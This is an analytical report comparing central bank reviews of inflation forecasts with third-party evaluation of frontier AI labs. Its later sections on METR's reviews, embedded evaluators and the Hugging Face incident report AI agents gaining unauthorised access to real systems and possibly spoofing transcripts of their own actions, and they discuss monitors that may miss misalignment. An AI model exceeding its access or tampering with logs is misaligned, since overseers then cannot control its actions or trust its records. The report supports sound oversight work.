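Working backwards, as in reverse stress testing, helps with the third check. Fed staff could have asked how high inflation would have to rise before near-zero interest rates became a serious mistake, and then what could push it that high. The scenario should also allow for a slow response. Goodhart notes that central banks react late because data are volatile and get revised, so a scenario in which the bank understands the shock immediately will be too mild.

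Scenarios need a limit on their severity, because an analyst can always invent a worse one and policymakers will stop reading if every scenario is a catastrophe. For inflation, the long historical record provides a sensible limit. AI has no such record, so its limit has to come from measured rates of progress and from what would defeat existing safeguards.

### The OECD's AI scenarios

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper, set out four scenarios using evidence up to October 2025. They range from a plateau to AI that matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks. The paper gives no probabilities, and concludes that the evidence can't rule out any of the four. It does include figures that others can check, based on METR's time horizons at a 50% success rate:

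| Scenario | Assumption about doubling time | Software tasks, mid-2030 | Using a computer, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 3 hours |
| Progress continues | No change | 24 days | Over a month |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Over a month |

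These are 24-hour days, so 24 days means 576 hours of human work, or more than three months in a full-time job.

The lowest software figure was already too low when the paper appeared in February 2026. By then, METR's estimate for the best model was about 12 hours, three times the level at which progress was supposed to stall until 2030. AI progress could still stall, but at a higher level.

The fast scenario was also too slow, at least at first. The calculation starts from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. Even if we count from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the accelerating path reaches only five to six hours by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated that model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. The comparison is imperfect because METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, but even the lower end of its uncertainty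 interval, 8.5 hours, is higher than the scenario's figure.

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary", and it matters a great deal. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one is shorter by a share *r*, all future doublings together take

$$D + D(1-r) + D(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{D}{r}$$

If *D* is seven months, the result is 70 months for a 10% reduction and 23 months for a 30% reduction. The paper estimates that the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 with a 30% reduction and in 2034 with a 3% reduction.

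The paper contained evidence for a more severe path. It lists a doubling time of 2.5 months for scientific reasoning, the fastest of its seven fields, compared with seven months for software. Applying the faster rate to software gives a time horizon of about 21 hours by April 2026, consistent with METR's estimate. The match could be luck, but using the fastest rate measured in a related field is a simple way to set a fast scenario, and less arbitrary than choosing a percentage.

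The decision check also applies to AI. If capability doubles every seven months, an alert at a quarter of the danger threshold gives 14 months' notice. If safeguards take that long to build, they would still be ready in time in a scenario where capability doubles every eight months, so that scenario wouldn't test the plan. With doubling times of three to four months, as METR recently estimated, the alert would come too late.

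### Other official and public exercises

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) came out in June, four months after the OECD paper. It has five scenarios on three capability paths. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks on the slowest path, matches most people at most cognitive tasks on the middle one, and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks on the fastest. Unlike in the OECD's set, none of its scenarios has AI progress stopping completely. The office says that estimating the scenarios' likelihoods is outside the report's scope.

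It replaced the office's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, written in 2023 and published in April 2025. For that report, the office chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to select the five most diverse and informative. This answers part of Goodhart's complaint, since others can see how the scenarios were chosen. But the experts weren't judging likelihood, so two slow scenarios out of five don't mean that slow progress has a 40% chance.

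The office focused its 2026 scenarios on broad outcomes in 2030 rather than advances by particular models, so that they would stay relevant for longer. This also makes them hard to score before 2030. *AI 2027* gave dated numbers, so people could grade it within a year and see its mistakes. The office's scenarios are meant mainly for testing policies. A department can check whether its plans for cyberattacks would survive the fastest path without knowing how likely that path is. The scenarios are less useful for working out which path the department is on.

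*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also presents five scenarios. According to the centre's summary, *The future of AI*, the scenarios range from "a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion" and were chosen partly to provoke thought. Such a wide range will probably include whatever happens, so its doing so would be little evidence of foresight.

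Official scenarios would be more useful for monitoring if each were published with a dated condition for withdrawing it. The OECD could have said, for example, that it would withdraw the scenario in which progress stalls if software time horizons passed eight hours before 2027. Barker worried that people would ask why a scenario had been dropped, and a published condition would explain the decision.

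## What the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve changed

Bernanke gave the Bank of England some advice it had received before. Reviewers had examined the Bank's forecasting in 2012 and 2015. The Bank accepted most of their proposals, but several of the faults they described remained when Bernanke began his review in 2023. Fed staff changed their methods without an outside review, mostly while inflation was still high.

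### The reviews of 2012 and 2015

The Bank of England kept interest rates very low while inflation climbed to 3.5% in January 2010, and blamed temporary factors such as oil and food prices. In May 2012 its governing body, the Court, commissioned three outside reviews, including one on forecasting by David Stockton, a former research director at the Fed. The Bank's *Forecast errors* quotes his finding that the Monetary Policy Committee had persistently predicted too much growth and too little inflation. City AM's *Bank told forecasts are flawed* reports his warning that the committee's standard explanations could become a "catechism of forecast errors".

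Stockton still judged the process and tools fundamentally sound, and offered 21 options for improving them. The Bank of England (2013) adopted four at once, planned to adopt nine more, wanted further analysis of four and rejected four. The rejected options were a separate staff forecast, individual forecasts from committee members, a published summary of those forecasts, and a vote on the final forecast. All four would have shown more clearly who believed what. The Bank thought that a second forecast could confuse the public and that differences between members were relatively small.

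The Bank of England's Independent Evaluation Office published *Evaluating forecast performance* in 2015, a year after the Bank's Court set up the office. The office reports to the chair of the Court and works at arm's length from the departments it examines. *Evaluating forecast performance* tested forecasts of 11 variables from 1997 to 2014, and an outside professor checked its methods. The inflation forecasts showed no statistically significant bias, but some two-year-ahead forecasts had done poorly since the financial crisis, which suggested "a tendency to assume too little persistence of economic shocks". The office advised the Bank to challenge its conventions more, for example on how quickly shocks fade.

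Six years later, the Bank again expected high inflation to fade sooner than it did. In *The Monetary Policy Committee's response to the Independent Evaluation Office*, the committee had promised more statistical models and more contact with outside experts. It had also promised to report regularly to the Court on formal tests that would quickly show when outcomes were moving away from forecasts. It saw merit in repeating the evaluation "in a few years' time", but the Bank published its next full evaluation more than ten years later, in January 2026.

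### What the earlier reviews failed to fix

| Weakness | Earlier advice | What Bernanke found |
|---|---|---|
| Few scenarios | Stockton suggested publishing some, and the Bank agreed | Two in 2015, then a few in 2021 and 2022 |
| High staff turnover | Stockton suggested longer stays in each job, and the Bank agreed | An average of about three years in a role |
| Small adjustments to the last forecast | Stockton criticised the habit, and the 2015 review asked for more challenge | Each forecast still started from the last one |
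| Little detail on the financial sector | Stockton asked for more | COMPASS, the main model, still had no detailed financial sector, though other models covered some of it |
| Weak use of past errors | Both reviews asked for more systematic evaluation | The system made it hard to use errors to improve the models |

The Bank of England acted on the earlier advice. In 2013 it published an enhanced evaluation, *Understanding the MPC's forecast performance since mid-2010*. Internal staff reports from 2015, released in 2024, analysed forecast errors in more detail than the public summaries. But some of the Bank's responses required no change to the forecast. On the financial sector, for example, its main next steps were a working paper about COMPASS and a seminar.

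Follow-up was also slow. In 2015 the evaluation office said it was too soon to assess the changes made after Stockton's review, which was reasonable because the Bank had responded less than three years earlier. The next official review began in 2023. Inflation errors were small from 2015 to 2019, so there was probably little pressure to start another review sooner.

### Old software and short stays in each job

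Bernanke considered the forecasting infrastructure the Bank's most serious problem. Staff had a database of several million data series, but its software was so out of date that finding a series or drawing a chart could take several extra steps and other programs. They often had to move results from one model to another by hand. Many models lacked regular maintenance, such as testing and re-estimation on new data. These problems left staff little time to produce scenarios or investigate why a forecast had failed.

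When a team neglects model maintenance, the problem tends to get worse. Suppose a team of 20 needs 16 people to produce each forecast, which leaves four to maintain the models. In a crisis the forecast takes 19 people, so only one is left for maintenance. A year later the crisis is over, but the models are in worse shape and even an ordinary forecast takes 18 people, which leaves two for a bigger repair job. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), Bernanke similarly told Parliament that the Bank had been dealing with urgent problems and answering criticism, and had not spent enough time on maintenance.

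The Bank's career structure also encouraged people to change roles. Bernanke's team surveyed 120 people in the departments that feed into the forecast. Of those who had been promoted, 45 had moved up by applying for a vacancy, 18 within their existing role and 22 in both ways. Someone who started a role in late 2018 would have worked on about 12 quarterly forecasts by autumn 2021 and might never have forecast inflation during a surge. At the Fed, it is not unusual for forecast leaders and specialists to have decades of experience in their area.

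Staff with doctorates were well suited to rebuilding the models, but only 45% of them spent at least a moderate amount of time on the forecast or related analysis, compared with 73% of other staff. Many believed that journal articles would help their careers more than policy work.

Better software and longer-serving staff would plausibly have helped the Bank recognise its mistakes sooner and understand them better. The lack of them does not explain the size of the Bank's errors in 2021 and 2022, since the Fed's more experienced staff also missed the surge in inflation.

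### The 12 recommendations by late 2026

When Bernanke's report came out in April 2024, the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. Dojan, in *Bank of England to embark on largest reform since gaining independence*, calls the resulting programme the largest reform since 1997.

| Recommendations | What Bernanke wanted | What the Bank had done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modern software for handling data | Began a replacement programme in early 2023, before the review |
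| 2–4 | Better upkeep of models; a new or rebuilt COMPASS; no assumption that inflation expectations always stay anchored | Updated COMPASS, which was still the central model in January 2026 |
| 5 | Regular study of errors and a readiness to change assumptions | Published an evaluation report and its code in January 2026 |
| 6 | Rewards for staff who build up expertise | Promised better incentives and career paths |
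| 7–8 | Scenarios for policymakers and the public | Published three scenarios in April 2026, then scenarios with a central forecast in July |
| 9–11 | Less emphasis on the central forecast, a shorter policy summary and no fan charts | Redefined the central forecast as a "reasonable baseline" |
| 12 | Infrastructure first, with extra resources | Planned to introduce the changes in stages |

The Bank of England was still using its COMPASS model in January 2026, which was consistent with Bernanke's description of its replacement or overhaul as a longer-term task. By then, staff had improved the treatment of energy, changed how quickly interest rates affect the economy in their policy models, and begun to review supply conditions more often. The Bank listed the labour market, the interaction of wages and prices, and inflation expectations as areas for future work. These areas were the most relevant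 to the persistent inflation after 2022, so the Bank had made more progress on energy, which caused the peak in inflation, than on the reasons inflation persisted.

The Bank of England used to describe its published forecast as the committee's "best collective judgement", which had no precise definition but in practice often meant something close to consensus. The forecast is now a projection, based on a staff proposal, that a majority of the committee considers a reasonable baseline. Members no longer have to negotiate until nearly everyone can accept the same numbers. The change moves the Bank partway towards the staff forecast it rejected in 2013.

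The Bank now describes its forecast more honestly, but the forecast still assumes that interest rates will follow market expectations and that the government will do only what it has announced. In August 2022, the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession because it assumed that the government would do nothing more about household energy bills, although few people expected that. That November, it forecast another long recession, largely because markets expected higher interest rates than the committee probably did. Calling such forecasts baselines warns readers not to treat them as the committee's own expectations, but it doesn't make them more accurate. The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand avoid much of the interest-rate problem by publishing forecasts of their own rates.

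Bank of England staff now plan to publish further evaluations in future years. *Learning from forecast errors*, a technical paper by Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, describes the methods behind the January 2026 evaluation report, and the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Methodology* is a guide to the code.

Because the code is public, outsiders can check the statistical tests and apply them to later forecasts. This partly makes up for the report's lack of independence. The 2015 evaluation came from an office outside the forecasting departments, but the foreword to the new report is by the Bank's chief economist, who runs the directorate that leads the forecast. Staff also choose which variables to examine, and may cover different ones in later editions. An advantage of a published series over private reports to the Court is that outsiders can see if it stops.

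### Scenarios during the 2026 energy shock

A war in the Middle East soon tested the new approach, making energy prices very hard to predict in spring 2026. The Bank of England dropped its single central forecast for that round, and its April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios instead. Committee member Alan Taylor, in *Central reservations*, compared the decision to a London Underground announcement that "the Central line is partially suspended".

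Committee members soon used the scenarios to explain what they might do. investingLive's *A slew of BOE officials are speaking including BOE head Bailey* (2026) summarises their remarks from May. Swati Dhingra thought interest rates were already high enough for the moderate scenario, B. Sarah Breeden said the Bank would have to act quickly, and possibly forcefully, if a long conflict began to feed strongly into wages and prices. Bernanke had hoped for statements like these, which tell the public how policy would respond to different events.

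He had recommended publishing scenarios together with a central forecast, however, and the Bank went back to that in July. The outlook chapter of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) contains a central projection, scenarios and simulations of different interest-rate policies. Omitting the central forecast for one round was defensible when energy prices were so uncertain. But if the Bank omitted it in every crisis, its record would have gaps when forecasting was hardest, and its average errors would look smaller than they should.

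### What Fed staff changed

Fed staff began changing their methods in 2021. They made several separate fixes and later reversed one of them, according to Peneva and colleagues.

**Supply indicators.** From March 2021, staff allowed for shortages in their forecast and followed indicators such as freight costs. They had no past surge to learn from, so they still had to judge how much these mattered for inflation.

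**Forecasts built from sectors.** Staff extended their sector-by-sector forecasts, which had mainly covered the next few months, further ahead. In a simple version, core inflation is the weighted sum

$$\pi = w_g\pi_g + w_h\pi_h + w_s\pi_s$$

where *g* is goods, *h* is housing, *s* is other services and each *w* is a share of spending. Suppose the shares are 25%, 15% and 60%, goods prices are flat and other services rise by 4%. If housing inflation is 3%, core inflation is 2.85%. If rents on new leases imply that housing inflation will instead reach 8%, core inflation will be 3.6%. An equation based only on unemployment and import prices would miss the extra three-quarters of a point.

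Staff may again find a separate excuse for each sector, as they did with cars and travel in spring 2021, and overlook a common cause.

From March 2022, the staff gave more weight to market rents. Of all their changes, this one has the strongest case for being kept, because leases delay the effect of new rents whether or not inflation is surging.

**An updating rule.** In December 2021 staff began to let their estimate of underlying inflation rise with actual inflation. A simple rule of this kind is

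$$\pi^{*}_t = \pi^{*}_{t-1} + \gamma\,(\pi_{t-1} - \pi^{*}_{t-1})$$

where π* is underlying inflation and γ is the share of the gap that it closes each quarter. Suppose π* is 2%, γ is 0.023, and inflation stays at 5% for two years. Underlying inflation then rises to about 2.5%, similar to the half-point that the staff's adjustment added at its peak. If inflation then drops back to 2% and stays there, the rule still puts underlying inflation at about 2.4% two years later.

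A rule that guards against forecasting too low while inflation is rising can make forecasts too high after inflation falls. Staff withdrew their rule after two years but kept part of the increase in their estimate.

### The Fed's 2025 strategy review

The Fed's public review of its policy strategy, completed in August 2025, was separate from the staff's earlier changes to forecasting. In the review, policymakers dropped their 2020 plan to follow periods of low inflation with inflation moderately above 2%, but kept the 2% target.

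The Fed's strategy still matters to its forecasts, because inflation depends partly on how people expect the Fed to respond. If the Fed no longer plans to allow some extra inflation after a weak period, its staff should not forecast as though it does. But the new strategy is not evidence of whether a rents model or a sector-based forecast works better.

The Fed describes parts of the staff forecast in the minutes of its meetings, but the full forecasts from 2026 would normally stay confidential until the early 2030s, so the public will have to wait to see most of what staff changed that year. The Bank of England's evaluation reports should show its changes much sooner.

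### An outside review and a staff self-study

Bernanke and the Fed staff looked at different things, which partly explains why they found different faults.

| | Bernanke's review | Fed staff's study | Bank's evaluation report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | An outsider, with help from the Bank's evaluation office | Three Board economists | Bank staff |
| Main subject | Forecasting process, tools and communication | Staff forecasts of inflation | Forecasts of inflation, growth, wages and unemployment |
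| Main evidence | About 60 interviews, one full forecast round and past forecasts | Confidential forecasts made at each meeting | Past forecasts, statistical tests and model reruns |
| Time from peak inflation to publication | About 18 months | About three years | Just over three years |

In autumn 2023, well after inflation had peaked, Bernanke watched staff and committee members prepare a forecast and attended the meetings where the committee set interest rates. He did not ask for transcripts of the 2021 meetings, which the Bank normally keeps private for eight years. So when Parliament's Treasury Committee asked about COMPASS's built-in return to 2% inflation, he could not say whether policymakers had taken that prediction seriously. The Fed study had access to the original staff forecasts and could trace how the staff's beliefs changed from one meeting to the next.

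Staff can be frank about their own equations, as Peneva and colleagues were, but they are less likely to publish criticism of the promotion system or the people who run their department. Bernanke could raise these problems because his career did not depend on the Bank, and his interviews gave staff a way to complain about software and bureaucracy. An outsider can still miss a weakness, as Stockton did when he considered the Bank's tools sound in 2012.

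**Independence.** Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the Bank's Court for an independent review, but the Court chose the reviewer and wrote the terms, which specified a forward-looking study rather than a judgement on past interest-rate decisions. Bernanke also relied on the Bank's evaluation office to gather data and carry out case studies. As a former Fed chair, he knew what to look for, but he may have been sympathetic to central bankers. He told the committee that he had once treated a burst of inflation as temporary at the Fed, and that it had passed.

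Bernanke's report took less time than the staff studies because he didn't try to explain every error in detail, but the studies produced numbers that he could not. Quick outside reviews are better for finding organisational problems and slower inside studies are better for finding faults in particular equations, so a central bank that commissions only one will probably miss something important.

### Did economic judgement matter more than presentation?

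Critics argue that better charts and clearer explanations would not have corrected a forecast based on a mistaken view of the economy. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* says the Bank probably relied too much on inflation expectations staying anchored when it treated the jump in inflation as temporary. The Observatory also finds it telling that the Bank "even needed basic advice" on managing data and developing models.

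Bernanke's evidence to the Treasury Committee largely supports the critics' main point. When the chair asked whether his recommendations would have stopped the Bank from treating the early price rises as temporary, he doubted it. He said central banks had made a "collective mistake" by expecting firms to repair their supply chains fairly quickly. He thought significant inflation was unavoidable in any case, because preventing it altogether would have required something close to a depression.

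The objection applies best to the recommendations on scenarios and communication. The Fed staff's adverse scenario in March 2021 was far too mild because it reflected the same beliefs as their main forecast. The objection applies less well to the recommendations on expectations, supply and errors, which are about economic judgement. Even there, a general instruction to challenge assumptions may achieve little. The Bank received that advice in 2015, and its forecasts after 2021 again underestimated how long inflation would last.

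A more specific rule would be harder to ignore. For example, the Bank could require staff to publish how fast they expect each large shock to fade, and to explain why if it fades more slowly than that for two quarters in a row. This goes further than Bernanke's recommendation, but it would let outsiders check whether the Bank was following his advice.

### Was the Bernanke review a missed opportunity?

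Several economists wanted Bernanke to go further. In King's College London's *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's forecast process*, Jens Larsen of Eurasia Group warned that the review could prove to be a missed "once in a generation opportunity". Jack Meaning of Barclays argued for giving the forecast to the staff, and Francesca Monti, an economist at UCLouvain, asked whether it was time to separate the staff's forecast from the committee's. Aikman and Barwell (2026), in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*, report extensive discussion of issues the review did not address.

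Bernanke left the Bank to decide later whether to publish its own interest-rate forecast, because this would be a very consequential step. He advised against separating staff and policymaker forecasts, as the Fed does, because that would break up the long-standing collaboration between committee members and staff. He had watched committee members question staff over several weeks and thought their involvement was broadly constructive.

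The critics have a good case that separate staff forecasts help a central bank learn from its errors, because the Fed's staff forecasts made mistakes much easier to trace. Each of the Bank's baselines now starts as a staff proposal, so the Bank could get much of the same benefit by keeping the original proposals and publishing them a few years later.

There is much less reason to think that either change would have prevented the errors. The Fed already had a separate staff forecast, and the central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand already published their own interest-rate paths, but all four banks missed the surge in inflation.

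### Have forecasts improved?

It is too early to say whether the Bank's reforms have made its forecasts more accurate. The January 2026 evaluation covers forecasts from 2015 to 2025, most of which came before the main changes. A three-year forecast made in early 2026 can't be scored until 2029.

A simple comparison of errors before and after the reforms would take far too long. Suppose the reforms reduce the root mean squared error (RMSE) to a share *k* of its old value. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the number of forecasts needed in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement is roughly

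$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{\ln(1/k)}\right)^2$$

For a 20% improvement, *k* is 0.8 and *n* is about 157. At four forecasts a year, that is about 39 years of forecasts before the reforms and another 39 after them. Neighbouring forecasts share many of the same shocks, so even more years would be needed. And if the later period were calmer, errors would shrink even without the reforms.

Comparing the Bank with outside forecasters removes most of that noise, because both face the same events. If their errors remained as correlated as in the past (0.97), about 15 independent forecasts would be enough to detect a 20% advantage. Forecasting one year ahead provides roughly one independent forecast a year, so collecting them could take 15 years. The comparison would also miss any improvement that outside forecasters made at the same time, perhaps by using the Bank's published methods.

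The Fed's staff made smaller forecast errors in 2023 and 2024, after changing their methods. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the changes helped, because supply chains were also recovering and inflation was coming down. To isolate the effect of the new methods, staff could run their 2019 methods on the data available in those years and compare the results with the forecasts they actually made.

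The Bank can test its new energy modelling more directly. Once the energy prices that followed the April 2026 shock are known, staff can put them into both the April 2026 and 2021 versions of COMPASS and compare the inflation each predicts with actual inflation. If the newer version comes closer, the improvement is probably real, at least for energy, because staff built it before they knew the outcome.

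## Who reviews the monitoring of AI

The central banks' post-mortems compared old forecasts with what happened and examined why they differed. AI also has outside reviews, many of them by METR, but most check a company's account of the present. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. They mainly assess whether Anthropic had good grounds for its conclusions about risk, not whether earlier forecasts came true.

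### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers risks including misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. It argued that its models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder forms.

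In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

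METR's review was lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

A reviewer can accept a conclusion while doubting the method behind it if other evidence supports the conclusion. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the method produces a "low" verdict 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it also produces that verdict 60% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" verdict reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to 6.6%. If it made that mistake 10% of the time, the chance would fall to 1.2%. A "low" verdict from a method that often misses high risk is therefore weak evidence, which is why METR had to rely on other evidence, in this case the models' limited capabilities. That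 evidence becomes weaker as models become more capable.

COMPASS, the Bank of England's forecasting model, assumed that inflation would return to 2%. The model's record in calm years couldn't show whether that assumption would hold, but the Bank at least found out from the monthly price figures. AI developers have a similar problem, though this comparison is an inference. A developer whose tests miss misalignment may not find out until something goes wrong.

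METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it found that the section on automated research in the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could see how METR's opinion changed in response to the planned revisions, much as the Fed's Tealbooks show how staff beliefs changed between meetings.

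### METR's assessment of research acceleration

METR had much better access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which companies sell AI use), mostly for analysing data.

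METR's headline estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate. The range around that estimate is wide:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

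METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how much is missing, but they can't repeat the analysis.

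Anthropic reported on this subject in August, and METR published a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

The public and private versions of the August report also differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

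"Less than two" summarized the central estimate fairly but conveyed the uncertainty poorly. The answer can also depend on whether the company counts total acceleration or only AI's contribution. If research runs at twice its old pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone raised the pace about 1.8 times. That would meet a threshold of two for total acceleration but not for AI's contribution.

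METR published its verdict on the July models in November, almost four months later. A delay that long could use up much of the advance warning an alert threshold gives.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is closer to a post-mortem, because it started from a known failure. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI did not pay for the work, which METR published on August 26. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says in its opening statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026), that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

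The investigators looked mainly at the agents' behaviour and apparent motives from July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The institution under review also set Bernanke's terms of reference, but he could examine forecasts from any year. A six-day investigation mostly of a single week can show what the agents did, but it is much less suited to finding out why a company's tests and managers did not anticipate it.

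The evidence was also less reliable than a central bank's archive. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed. AI agents may be able to tamper with the record of their own actions, whereas inflation doesn't alter the forecasts written about it. Investigators therefore need logs that the agents can't change.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can also reveal problems before the outsiders read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

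According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside their companies. None of them could block publication, but METR did not design the pilot to hold them firmly to account.

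### Who can redact, delay or block a report

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, including company equipment and workspace. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), compares their access to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can no longer veto what the METR staff publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

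OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

| Work | Access | Company's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
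| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | Eleven weeks, interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the best evidence |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; can require narrow redactions |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Six days on site | Could redact |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Agreed scope for each group | Can redact and request delays |

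The OpenAI pilots vary in length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that spent four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but concludes that the pilot falls short of the promise. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work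 with independent auditors or evaluators.

On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps enough to prevent a clear finding. Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. If Apollo had lacked that right, readers might have taken an inconclusive report as mildly reassuring.

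### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic likens its embedded METR team to resident bank examiners. Both work inside the firm and see problems that outsiders would learn about much later, if at all.

Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. In the United States, examiners of national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can order a bank to stop a risky practice, fine it or remove its executives. If METR concludes that Anthropic has passed a danger threshold, it can publish that conclusion and hope that the company, its customers or a government responds.

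METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential. The public can read METR's opinion of Anthropic's risk report, with redactions.

Legal powers also don't guarantee that anyone uses them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Fed published a critical review of its own supervision seven weeks later. American law also requires an inspector general to review the regulator's work when a bank failure causes a large enough loss to the deposit insurance fund.

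AI monitoring appears to have no equivalent duty. If METR or a government institute judges a model safe and it then causes a disaster, nobody has to investigate what the evaluators missed. Voluntary access can be a good way to learn how to inspect an AI company, but AI evaluation would be much more comparable to bank examination if a public body could compel access, order changes and had to answer for its own mistakes.

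### Legal duties to forecast and report

Among existing rules, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the text published in July 2025, a signatory must define tiers of risk and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

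That already provides the material for a forecast evaluation, but the code does not appear to require companies to grade their old estimates. Companies send the full documents to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where these would help to assess or reduce the risk.

The code also covers reassessment. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points that they set in advance, and review their whole safety framework at least once a year. They generally update the AI Office on their most capable models every six months. For serious incidents, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

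| Incident | Deadline under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them. When the code came out, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

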